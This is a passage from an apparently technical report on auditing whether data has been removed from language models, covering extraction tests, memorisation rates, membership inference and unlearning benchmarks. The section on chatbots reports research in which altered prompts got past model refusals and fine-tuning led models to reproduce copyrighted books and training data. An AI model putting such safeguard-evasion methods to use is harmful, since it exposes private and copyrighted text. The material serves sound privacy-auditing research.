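These percentages are high because the sample favours repeated text. In a random sample, the largest model recovered the last 50 tokens of 1,000-token sequences 7% of the time, the smallest 4%, and GPT-2 2%. Carlini and colleagues estimated from such results that the 6-billion-parameter model could reproduce at least 1% of The Pile that GPT-2 could not. That is millions of times the share that the 2020 attack had found in GPT-2. The models differ, but the later researchers also knew exactly which text to try to extract.

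Carlini and colleagues conclude that auditing a model correctly probably requires prompting it with training data, because nobody knows another way to find text that the model reproduces only when given a long, exact prompt. The retailer therefore needs to keep a copy of the customer's conversation until the audit is over.

The evaluator should also check whether the output appears anywhere in the training data, not just whether it matches the expected suffix. For sequences that appear 100 times in The Pile, the model gave the right continuation 15.8% of the time, but 32.6% of its outputs appeared somewhere in the training data. A model given the opening of one customer's conversation might continue with text from another customer's.

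### Rates do not carry over between models

Larger models also memorised more in other model families, but the rates varied widely. T5 models, which learn by filling in gaps, memorised far less. A 3-billion-parameter T5 reproduced 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size reproduced 53.6%. In T5, memorisation did not always increase with the number of copies. Sequences with 138 to 158 copies were reproduced more often than those with 159 to 196, because many in the first group consisted mainly of blank space. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, also found more memorisation with longer prompts and generally with larger models, but the largest model in one family memorised less than expected.

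Removing duplicates before training cut the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It did not help with sequences that had more than about 100 copies, probably because near-copies remained. A 66-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family, trained on deduplicated data that overlapped with The Pile, reproduced less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or the slightly different mix of data.

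Developers therefore have to test their own models, and several publish the results. Meta's report on Llama 3 and Google's on Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, use the prefix-and-suffix test with greedy decoding. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 also counts near matches, which far outnumbered exact ones. Google reported no detectable memorisation on the 50-token test for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch with differential privacy and released in September 2025.

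Such rates are averages over a sample of the training data. If a test extracts none of 10,000 random passages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 passages in a dataset of a billion. A published rate for a base model also doesn't cover the 1,000 conversations on which the retailer later fine-tuned it.

### Counting the attempts

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, but chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and people can ask more than once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how likely a passage is to appear within a given number of attempts. If the model produces the suffix with probability q on each attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

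chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To reach a chance of p, an attacker needs at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) attempts.

| Probability per attempt (q) | Attempts for even odds | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate q directly, without making these attempts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right.

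Greedy decoding can miss passages that ordinary use would reveal. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of 0.99 each, but at one position it gives the right token 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token there, so the test records no extraction. Someone who samples will get the whole suffix 27% of the time, and has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues warn that the extraction rates in model reports could therefore differ substantially from what users encounter.

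Greedy decoding can also recover a passage that sampling would almost never produce. If every token of the suffix has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding always picks the right token and recovers the passage in one attempt, although the probability of sampling the whole suffix, q, is only about 8 in a trillion. A passage with a low q may therefore still be extractable, so an audit should use both methods.

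Prompts in real use also contain more than a prefix. A retailer's chatbot might put the return policy or a product page before each question. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such additions using 50,000 web passages and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They calculated the probability of a 32-token suffix given the prefix alone, the prefix preceded by a related document, and the prefix preceded by an unrelated one.

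The extra text lowered extraction on average. But many passages stayed above the researchers' threshold in all three conditions, especially when the prefix was long, and some crossed it only when a document was added. Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the threshold. The researchers used a fixed probability of about one in nine million instead of deriving the threshold from control records, so some passages above it may have been predictable without having been memorised. An audit of a chatbot should still include the instructions and documents it normally receives, as well as the bare prefix.

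### Comparing with text the model never saw

A model can pass an extraction test for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly test. They asked a version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, to repeat a passage from the prompt. It copied 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly, and 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training.

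The same problem affects a more serious method, which searches for a string of odd tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence. The sentence counts as memorised if the string is shorter. With a slightly relaxed definition of success, Cooper and colleagues got this to work on Llama 2 13B for a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It worked equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

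Their remedy is to put control records through exactly the same procedure. The controls should match the tested record in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the score, which here is the probability of the suffix. If there are N controls, the evaluator calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the record) / (N + 1)

Suppose the retailer has 999 similar conversations that it never used for training, and four of them score at least as high as the customer's. The conformal p-value is then (1 + 4) / (1 + 999) = 0.005.

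A conversation that was not in the training data would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, as an unseen canary would, so its chance of ranking in the top five is 5 in 1,000. This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties can only make the test more cautious. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001 because the conversation itself counts as one of the 1,000.

The guarantee applies to each record separately. If the retailer tests 200 removed records and flags every p of 0.005 or less, it should expect one false alarm if the model shows no trace of any of them. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across the 200 tests below 5% would require at least 3,999 controls. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true rate exceeds 0.1% for 44% of such sets but stays below 0.18% for 95% of them.

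The test's accuracy depends on the controls. If they are less predictable than the tested records, perhaps because the retailer took them from a period with new products and unfamiliar names, the threshold will be too low and the test will wrongly flag too many records as memorised. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss memorised records. Cooper and colleagues found 12 contaminated controls among 5,000 Wikipedia passages, even though all the passages came from articles dated after the model's training cutoff. At the strictest setting, removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

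### A quarter of the short matches

Cooper and colleagues then used the comparison to test how reliable ordinary extraction rates are. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and, as controls, 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text by greedy decoding.

With ten-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the controls gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%. So about 24% of the apparent extraction rate is what the test would report for text that the model could not have memorised. The comparison does not identify which matches are false. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 0.04%, which came from a single control that turned out to be contaminated.

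A lower extraction rate can therefore be better evidence of memorisation. The researchers also scored each suffix by its probability and set the threshold so that about 0.1% of controls would exceed it. The threshold was 0.95 for ten-token suffixes, because many short continuations are easy to predict, and 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they found memorisation in 1.06% of passages with ten-token suffixes and 2.64% with 50-token suffixes.

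Model size also still has an effect after this correction. In a similar test with 50-token suffixes at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the rates were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70% for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The two larger models are indistinguishable at this threshold, but the largest has a clearly higher rate at looser ones.

Cooper and colleagues also reject the conclusion, which some readers have drawn from the experiment by Liu and colleagues, that extraction is unreliable evidence. In that experiment, a newly trained model completed passages whose exact copies the researchers had deleted. Near-copies remained in the training data, so Cooper and colleagues count many of these passages as members and their completion as memorisation. On either view, it is not enough for the retailer to delete one exact copy of a conversation if a lightly edited copy stays in the retain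 set.

### Memorised text that never appears

Cooper and colleagues tested three more books in the same way as *The Da Vinci Code*, setting the threshold for each at the highest score in a later book by the same author. Because neighbouring passages overlap, this threshold has no certified false-positive rate.

The thresholds were very low. For *The Hunger Games* the threshold was 10⁻²⁷, and 53.3% of the book was above it. For Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* it was 10⁻²⁴, and 31.3% of the book was above it. Much of this text was well above the threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold for *The Hunger Games* by a factor of 100,000, 46.4% of the book was still above it.

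In practice, nobody will see a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁷ by sampling. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison with controls and that a fixed procedure can almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. The procedure can be random sampling or a search that tracks many possible continuations at once, which can recover some improbable passages with roughly the computation needed for 20 samples. With 100,000 attempts per passage, allowing up to five tokens to differ raises the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* from 12.3% to 18.7%.

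Suppose the retailer updates its model and the customer's conversation then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, while the most probable of 999 controls has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The model will pass an audit that only tries to extract the conversation, because no customer is likely to see the text. It will fail an audit that compares probabilities, with a p-value of 0.001. The model's probabilities very probably still reflect training on the conversation, so the update has not succeeded when judged against exact retraining.

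Failing to find memorisation proves much less than finding it. The fourth book in the study, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, was certainly in the training data, yet only one of its passages scored above the threshold. If Finder had asked Meta to remove the book and Meta had done nothing, both kinds of audit would have found almost no trace of it, and the unchanged model would have passed. An audit therefore also needs scores from before the update, as it does with canaries. Even a large drop in a record's score shows only that the prompt and scoring method used no longer detect the record.

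### Chatbots in public use

Most of these experiments used base models, which continue text. Developers train chatbots further to answer questions and refuse some requests, and this training makes extraction look much harder than it is.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first repeated the 2020 attack on open models at a far larger scale. They recovered 591,475 different 50-token training sequences from a billion tokens of output by the largest GPT-Neo model, and more than 30 million from 500 times as much output. The same attack recovered almost nothing from ChatGPT. The researchers then found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and output training data at about 150 times its normal rate. They extracted more than 10,000 different training examples for about $200. ChatGPT's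 training as a chatbot had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two models complied at once. The other two refused until the researchers had tried many slightly altered versions of the request, and the number of versions gives an idea of the effort. The measure counts only long, nearly word-for-word stretches. These are the best runs for the first Harry Potter book:

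| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The figures cannot be used to rank the models because the researchers used different settings for each. Most of their runs on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. They notified the four companies in September 2025 and found 90 days later that the method still worked on some of the systems.

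These results are weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a private conversation. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised, and a famous novel is likely to appear in a training set many times, in whole or in quotations, whereas the customer's conversation appears once. But the results show that a refusal is not evidence that data has been removed. If the retailer trains its model to decline questions about the customer, a few polite requests for her address will make the removal look successful even if the model still has it memorised.

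### Fine-tuning can bring text back

Further training can undo a refusal. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, teaching them to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of a book left out of the fine-tuning. The longest stretch of Yann Martel's *Life of Pi* that GPT-4o reproduced grew from about 16 words before fine-tuning to more than 300 afterwards. The longest stretch from any book was around 460 words. Because the fine-tuning had left these books out, the text must have come from the models' original training.

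The study is better known for its claim that a fine-tuned model can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this number is invalid because it counts every match of five or more words anywhere in the book and adds up the matches from 100 attempts on each excerpt. The prompts also contain detailed summaries of the passages, so a model can produce the same five words just by following the summary. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reports that 20–51% of the book was memorised, even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

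One of the study's own checks supports this criticism. GPT-4o scored 6.3% on *The Handmaid's Tale* before fine-tuning and 19.4% after fine-tuning on invented stories, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would show how high the score goes without memorisation, but the study did not do this.

Cooper, who also co-wrote the studies led by Hayes, Nasr and Ahmed, accepts the long matches as genuine. Earlier researchers had used fine-tuning to extract newspaper articles from ChatGPT. So the effect is real, but nobody has a sound estimate of its size. It was also expensive to demonstrate, with Cooper putting the cost of generating the text with GPT-4o alone at about $11,500 for 81 books, or roughly $140 a book. Anyone repeating the experiment also needs a copy of the book to write the summaries.

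For a removal audit, the long matches matter more than the disputed percentage because they show that a model can reproduce hundreds of words of a text after training on something else, even when ordinary prompts had revealed no trace of it. If the retailer's model will be open to further fine-tuning, the evaluator should fine-tune a copy on unrelated conversations and repeat the extraction test, with controls that go through the same steps.

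### Refusals and filters

An output filter is even further from removal than a refusal, because it checks only the finished text and blocks anything on a list, leaving the weights unchanged. It can work well against accidental disclosure of a phone number. But according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), blocking word-for-word copies makes a model more likely to output slightly altered ones. A filter that looks for the customer's ten digits in a row may miss them if they are separated by spaces or written out as words.

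Whether memorised text in the weights matters if nobody can extract it is partly a legal question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they find that result unsatisfying as policy. Someone who asks for their personal data to be removed may reasonably want more than for it to be hard to extract. The retailer can keep a filter as a second safeguard, but it should run the audit with the filter switched off, because otherwise a pass may show only that the filter recognised the prompts.

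## Membership inference: telling whether a record was used in training

A membership test needs only the probabilities that a model gives a record's tokens, whereas extraction requires the model to produce the text. The main difficulty is that some records are much more predictable than others, which usually affects the test's score more than whether the model was trained on them.

### Why a low loss is not enough

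Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference for machine-learning models in 2017. They trained shadow models to imitate the target model, using data whose membership the attacker knows, and then trained a classifier to recognise members from a model's outputs. A simpler test soon followed, which classifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, since training lowers the loss on the training data.

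Suppose the retailer's refund letter has a loss of 0.90 under the served model and the customer's conversation has a loss of 2.65. (These numbers and the later ones in this example are invented.) Any threshold low enough to exclude the letter also excludes the conversation. But a model trained without this copy of the letter would give it a loss of about 0.91, because the letter is simple and other conversations contain it too. A model trained without the customer's conversation would give it a loss of about 2.90. Including each record in training therefore lowered the conversation's loss by about 0.25 and the letter's by only about 0.01, yet the test ranks the letter as the likelier member.

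Carlini and colleagues found that the loss test was poor at confidently identifying members on their image classifier, but it correctly identified all of the 1% of images with the highest losses as non-members. A very high loss is good evidence that a model did not train on a record, but a low loss may only mean that the record is easy. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences, making 20 passes through the text. The loss test was right about 50.0% of the sentences, the same as guessing. Shadow models alone did not solve the problem. On the image classifier, the 2017 method found only 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because it also ignores how hard each record is.

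### LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own method, LiRA, compares a record's score with the scores that the same record gets from other models:

1. Draw many random halves of a pool of records and train a reference model on each half, using the target model's training procedure. Each record is then in the training data of about half the models.
2. Score the record with every reference model, keeping the scores from models that trained on it apart from the rest.
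3. Fit a bell curve to each of the two sets of scores. This requires only a mean and a standard deviation.
4. Score the record with the target model, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.

The result is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the score is if the record was used in training than if it was not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test finds more members than an exact likelihood-ratio test with the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test, because it reduces each model to one score and assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

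Here is the calculation for the customer's conversation and the refund letter, with 128 reference models:

| | Conversation | Refund letter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in 64 models trained with it | 2.60 | 0.90 |
| Mean loss in 64 models trained without it | 2.90 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation in both groups | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Loss under the served model | 2.65 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.02 |

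When both curves have the same standard deviation σ, the ratio is

exp{[(loss − mean without)² − (loss − mean with)²] / 2σ²}

The ratio for the conversation is exp[(0.0625 − 0.0025) / 0.02] = exp(3), or about 20. The ratio for the letter is 1.02, which is almost no evidence either way.

A likelihood ratio of 20 gives a 95% probability of membership if the record was equally likely to be a member or a non-member beforehand, but only about 17% if there is one member for every 100 non-members. In practice, the auditor uses control records to set the threshold, as in the extraction tests.

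The same reference models can be used to test every record in the pool. An offline version uses only models trained without the record to estimate how often such a model would give a loss as low as the one observed. The loss on the customer's record is 2.5 standard deviations below the "without" mean, and such a model would give a loss that low about 0.6% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full version's.

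On images, LiRA found far more members than earlier attacks, but language was harder. Against the small GPT-2 model, with 256 reference models, it classified 65.6% of the sentences correctly and found 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Cheaper scores and what they assume

Training 256 reference models is feasible for a small fine-tuned model but not for a large one trained from scratch, so researchers have looked for ways to correct for a record's difficulty with only one or two models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared the plain loss with the first four scores below. Gulati and Wunder use the fifth in their removal audit.

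| Score | Calculation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Loss minus the loss under a different model | The other model finds the same texts difficult and did not train on the record |
| Compression | Loss divided by the text's compressed size | Text that compresses well is also easy for a language model |
| Neighbourhood | Loss minus the average loss of slightly altered copies | Without training, the record would score much like its altered copies |
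| Min-K% | Average loss over the k% least probable tokens | Training shows most clearly in the tokens that are hardest to predict |
| Base calibration | Loss after fine-tuning divided by the base model's loss | Fine-tuning lowers the loss on all unseen records by a similar proportion |

The four-token passage with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.15, but Min-K% with k = 50 uses only the two least probable tokens and gives 1.84. The method is based on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on the text raises their probability. It is poorly suited to testing for the customer's phone number. A random digit that the model has not memorised has a loss of about 2.3, and if the rest of the conversation averages 3, the digits will not be among the least probable tokens. Min-K% would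 then exclude them whether or not the model had memorised them.

A suitable reference model is hard to find. It should be trained on the same kind of data as the target model but share few of the same records, and developers all collect the same public web pages. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models, and most worked poorly.

Base calibration avoids that problem for a fine-tuned model, because the base model is available and has not seen the fine-tuning data. But it can fail to separate what the model learned from one record from what it learned from the others. If the base model gives the refund letter a loss of 1.80 and the customer's conversation 3.20, the ratios of fine-tuned to base loss are 0.50 and 0.83. The letter again looks more likely to be a member, but its loss fell because dozens of other conversations contain it. LiRA avoids this error because its models trained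 without the record still train on the others.

### Tests that detected the date

By 2023, several papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 on large pretrained models, using scores that take little compute. Duan and colleagues doubted these results and tested the scores on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The Pythia models were trained on The Pile, whose makers had set aside a test portion, so members and non-members came from the same sources. For the largest model trained on the deduplicated data, the AUC over the whole collection was 0.513 for the loss, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference-model score. The AUC was clearly higher only on computer code, at around 0.7.

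One reason they give is that large models usually see each text about once among billions of others. In a separate set of models, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes through the data. The other reason is that texts share phrases, which blurs the line between members and non-members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data.

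Duan and colleagues then replaced the unseen Wikipedia passages with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training data ended. The AUC of the reference-model score on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, because the test was now detecting how recent an article was. Choosing unseen passages that shared few phrases with the training data also raised the AUC of the loss test on Wikipedia, from 0.516 to 0.666.

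The most widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, is flawed by design because its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and its non-members are pages from 2023 or later. BookMIA similarly takes its members from books that GPT-3 is known to have memorised and its non-members from books first published in 2023 or later. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate the two groups without using a language model. On WikiMIA, they looked for dates in the text and guessed "member" if none was later than 2022. This found 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A simple classifier based on which words a page contains found 94.7%. On BookMIA, the same kind of classifier reached an AUC of 0.914, against 0.880 for the best attack. It still reached 0.803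 when no author appeared in both its training and test data, so it was not just recognising characters' names.

Das and colleagues beat the published attacks on all eight datasets they examined, including some whose makers had tried to remove differences between members and non-members. In one dataset, physics, mathematics and computer-science papers posted in February 2023 were compared with papers posted in March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which came out that month. In another dataset, of image captions, members and non-members matched closely on average, but unusual captions still identified many members. These benchmarks therefore cannot show whether the published attacks detect memorisation.

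In the review *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion about six datasets that more than ten papers had used. Newer benchmarks have the same flaw. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between the two groups in most of the recent benchmarks it checked, and *CheckMIABench* (2026) still describes building a correct benchmark for pretrained models as notoriously difficult.

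The most careful recent attempt is *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which covers several stages of training for the open OLMo 2 models. It matches members and non-members in three respects and checks the non-members against the training data. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.68, which is better than the results of Duan and colleagues but too low for confident decisions about individual texts. Curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than anything else.

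The retailer would have the same problem if its controls came from a period when it sold different products. Before using any membership score, the auditor should train a simple word-based classifier to separate the two groups. If it succeeds, the controls are unsuitable, but even if it fails, the groups may still differ in ways it did not detect.

### Strong attacks on language models

The near-chance results could mean either that language models leak little about membership or that the scores that need little compute are weak. Hayes and colleagues tested this by running LiRA at a scale nobody had tried on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of C4, a public collection of web text. In the largest experiment, each model trained on 50 million texts drawn from a pool of 100 million, so the controls differed from the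 members only by chance.

With 128 reference models per attack, LiRA clearly did better than guessing, but not by much. When the researchers trained each model for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, the AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for one with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest. More reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling the number from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Scores that take little compute are therefore part of the problem, but even an attack that takes a lot of compute finds only a modest signal in models trained this way.

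Repeating training data makes membership much easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. In a larger model that went through its data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Texts that a model saw late in training also tended to be easier to detect. Fine-tuning comes last and often goes through a small dataset several times, so the retailer's model is at greater risk on both counts, and low AUCs for pretrained models should not reassure its customers.

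*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) suggests comparing the loss on test data with the loss on training data as a rough warning of membership inference risk that doesn't require running an attack. The ratio of the two losses was closely related to LiRA's success. But the ratio describes the whole dataset, so it may barely change even when one conversation leaves a strong trace in the model.

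### Verdicts that change with the random seed

An AUC also doesn't measure how stable the verdict on a single record is. To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random order of the texts. They attacked all 127 versions with one set of reference models. The AUC hardly varied, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007.

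Decisions on individual records varied widely between versions. At a false-positive rate of 2%, LiRA's decisions on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with about half the versions classifying the record as a member and half as a non-member. For 39.8% of members, two randomly chosen versions disagreed at least 40% of the time. The corresponding shares among non-members were 0.03% and 0.2%, because the threshold is set so that few non-members come near it.

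The reference models also add randomness. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) compared repeated runs of several attacks and found that those using shadow models identified noticeably different members each time. The loss test did not, because it trains no shadow models.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that when the verdict on a record varies between training runs like a coin flip, a correct verdict reflects the random seed rather than reliable knowledge about the record. That may be too strict for an audit, which concerns one served model. A flag is still evidence that the record was used in training, because the test flags only 2% of non-members. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that it wasn't. If a member is flagged in only half of training runs, an auditor who tests one model will miss it half the time, even when nobody has removed anything.

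### Can a membership test prove that a model used someone's data?

Writers and artists who sue AI companies want to prove that a model trained on their work. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that a membership test can't do this for a large commercial model. To convince a judge, the claimant must show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that models retrained without the work would rarely produce the same result. An outsider has only one model, doesn't know its training data and can't afford to train another.

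The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model has certainly not seen. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose half of the models not trained on a certain article give it a loss of 0, and the other half give it a loss of 1. Every other unseen article always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags an article as training data when its loss is below 0.5 never flags the other articles, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero, but for this article the rate is 50%.

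More careful choices of comparison text have their own problems. A claimant can compare articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, but the developer may have collected that newspaper's articles a year earlier, in which case none of the compared articles were in the training data. Another proposal is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publication affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles that use the name.

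Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag unseen records that closely resemble training records. A company accused in court could therefore discredit the auditor by showing how often the test is wrong about such records.

Random selection avoids much of this problem. A news site could hide a random nine-digit number, called a canary, in the code of each article's page, where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. If the test counts a rank in the model's top ten million of the billion possible numbers as evidence of training, its false-positive rate is at most 1%, whatever the model and its training data. This works only if the number does not spread to other pages. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarked text and the extraction of long word-for-word passages as evidence.

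Researchers can get a similar guarantee by randomly choosing which real records to train on and which to hold out, one of the remedies that Meeus and colleagues recommend. The share of held-out records that the test flags is then a fair estimate of its false-positive rate. This rate is an average over records, and the rate for an unusual record may be much higher.

### What this means for a removal audit

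The retailer is far better placed than a claimant in court because it knows what it trained on. If it has 1,200 conversations, it can set aside 200 at random before fine-tuning on the other 1,000. After a removal, the auditor can check whether the removed conversations score like the 200 held out.

Customers who ask for erasure are not a random sample. Their conversations may be longer than average, or contain more complaints and personal details, so they could score differently from the held-out ones even after a perfect removal. Running the test on an exactly retrained model reveals this difference, since the AUC there should be close to 0.5. Gulati and Wunder require this check before they use a membership score, and BookMIA was the benchmark that failed it. The retailer can also measure the false-positive rate, which an outsider cannot, by retraining its small model many times without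 the customer's conversation and counting how often the loss is as low by chance.

As with canaries and extraction, a pass is weak evidence of removal unless the test could detect the records beforehand. On the small GPT-2 model, LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would fail to flag 98.6% of the records that were supposed to be removed, even if the developer had done nothing.

Testing many removed records together is more sensitive than testing them one at a time. With 200 removed records and 200 suitable controls, the AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.03 by chance alone, so a result of 0.558 is only suggestive. With 2,000 of each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.009 and the same result is overwhelming evidence of a remaining trace, although the auditor still could not tell which records left it.

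Ordinary membership tests were also not designed for records removed by approximate unlearning. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, point out that such a record has been through training and then an update that pushes the other way, which can leave it looking different from a record the model never saw. Suppose the update raises the loss on the customer's conversation to 4.50, while models that never trained on it give a loss of about 2.90, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A test that looks for low losses will not flag it, but someone who knows the expected loss could tell from the abnormally high value that the conversation had been singled out. An audit should therefore flag scores unusual in either direction.

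Sun and colleagues propose replacing the membership test with an estimate of how far the removed records have moved from members towards non-members. They compare the model's internal features for all three groups and treat the removed records as a mixture of members and non-members. If the best-fitting mixture is 70% non-member, they report a forgetting rate of 70%. The method requires access to the model's internals, but it needs much less computation than LiRA because it uses no reference models. However, a record that the update has pushed well past the non-members fits no such mixture, and the estimate cannot exceed 100%.

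## The TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, and models that passed but still leaked

Researchers mostly test approximate unlearning methods on public benchmarks, which supply the training data, the forget set and the scoring, so anyone can compare methods on the same task. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% judged success by two lists of questions, one about the removed data and one about what the model should keep. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers. TOFU covers invented people, and WMDP covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

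### Two hundred invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They specified every author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, because in a first attempt GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". They then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. Since the authors do not exist, a model could only have learned about them from this fine-tuning.

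The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), with 40, 200 or 400 questions respectively. Fine-tuning on 4,000 short answers takes little computation, so researchers can also train the reference model that an audit needs, using only the questions and answers about the other authors.

The main score starts from the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with the right one:

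truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

Each probability is an average per token, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. Maini and colleagues reword the right answer because training may have raised the probability of the original wording specifically. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones an average of 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. A model that knows nothing about the author should have a ratio closer to 1.

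An evaluator calculates this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the updated model and once with the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios. At each possible value, it compares the two models' shares of questions with ratios at or below that value, then records the largest difference. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. A separate score, model utility, combines nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

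Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none worked. When the task was to remove two authors, forget quality on Llama 2 7B never rose above 0.01. With more authors, some methods reached high forget quality but made the model useless. One updated model answered a question about an author's plans by repeating the word "running". Methods then improved quickly, and by June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors.

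### What a high p-value leaves open

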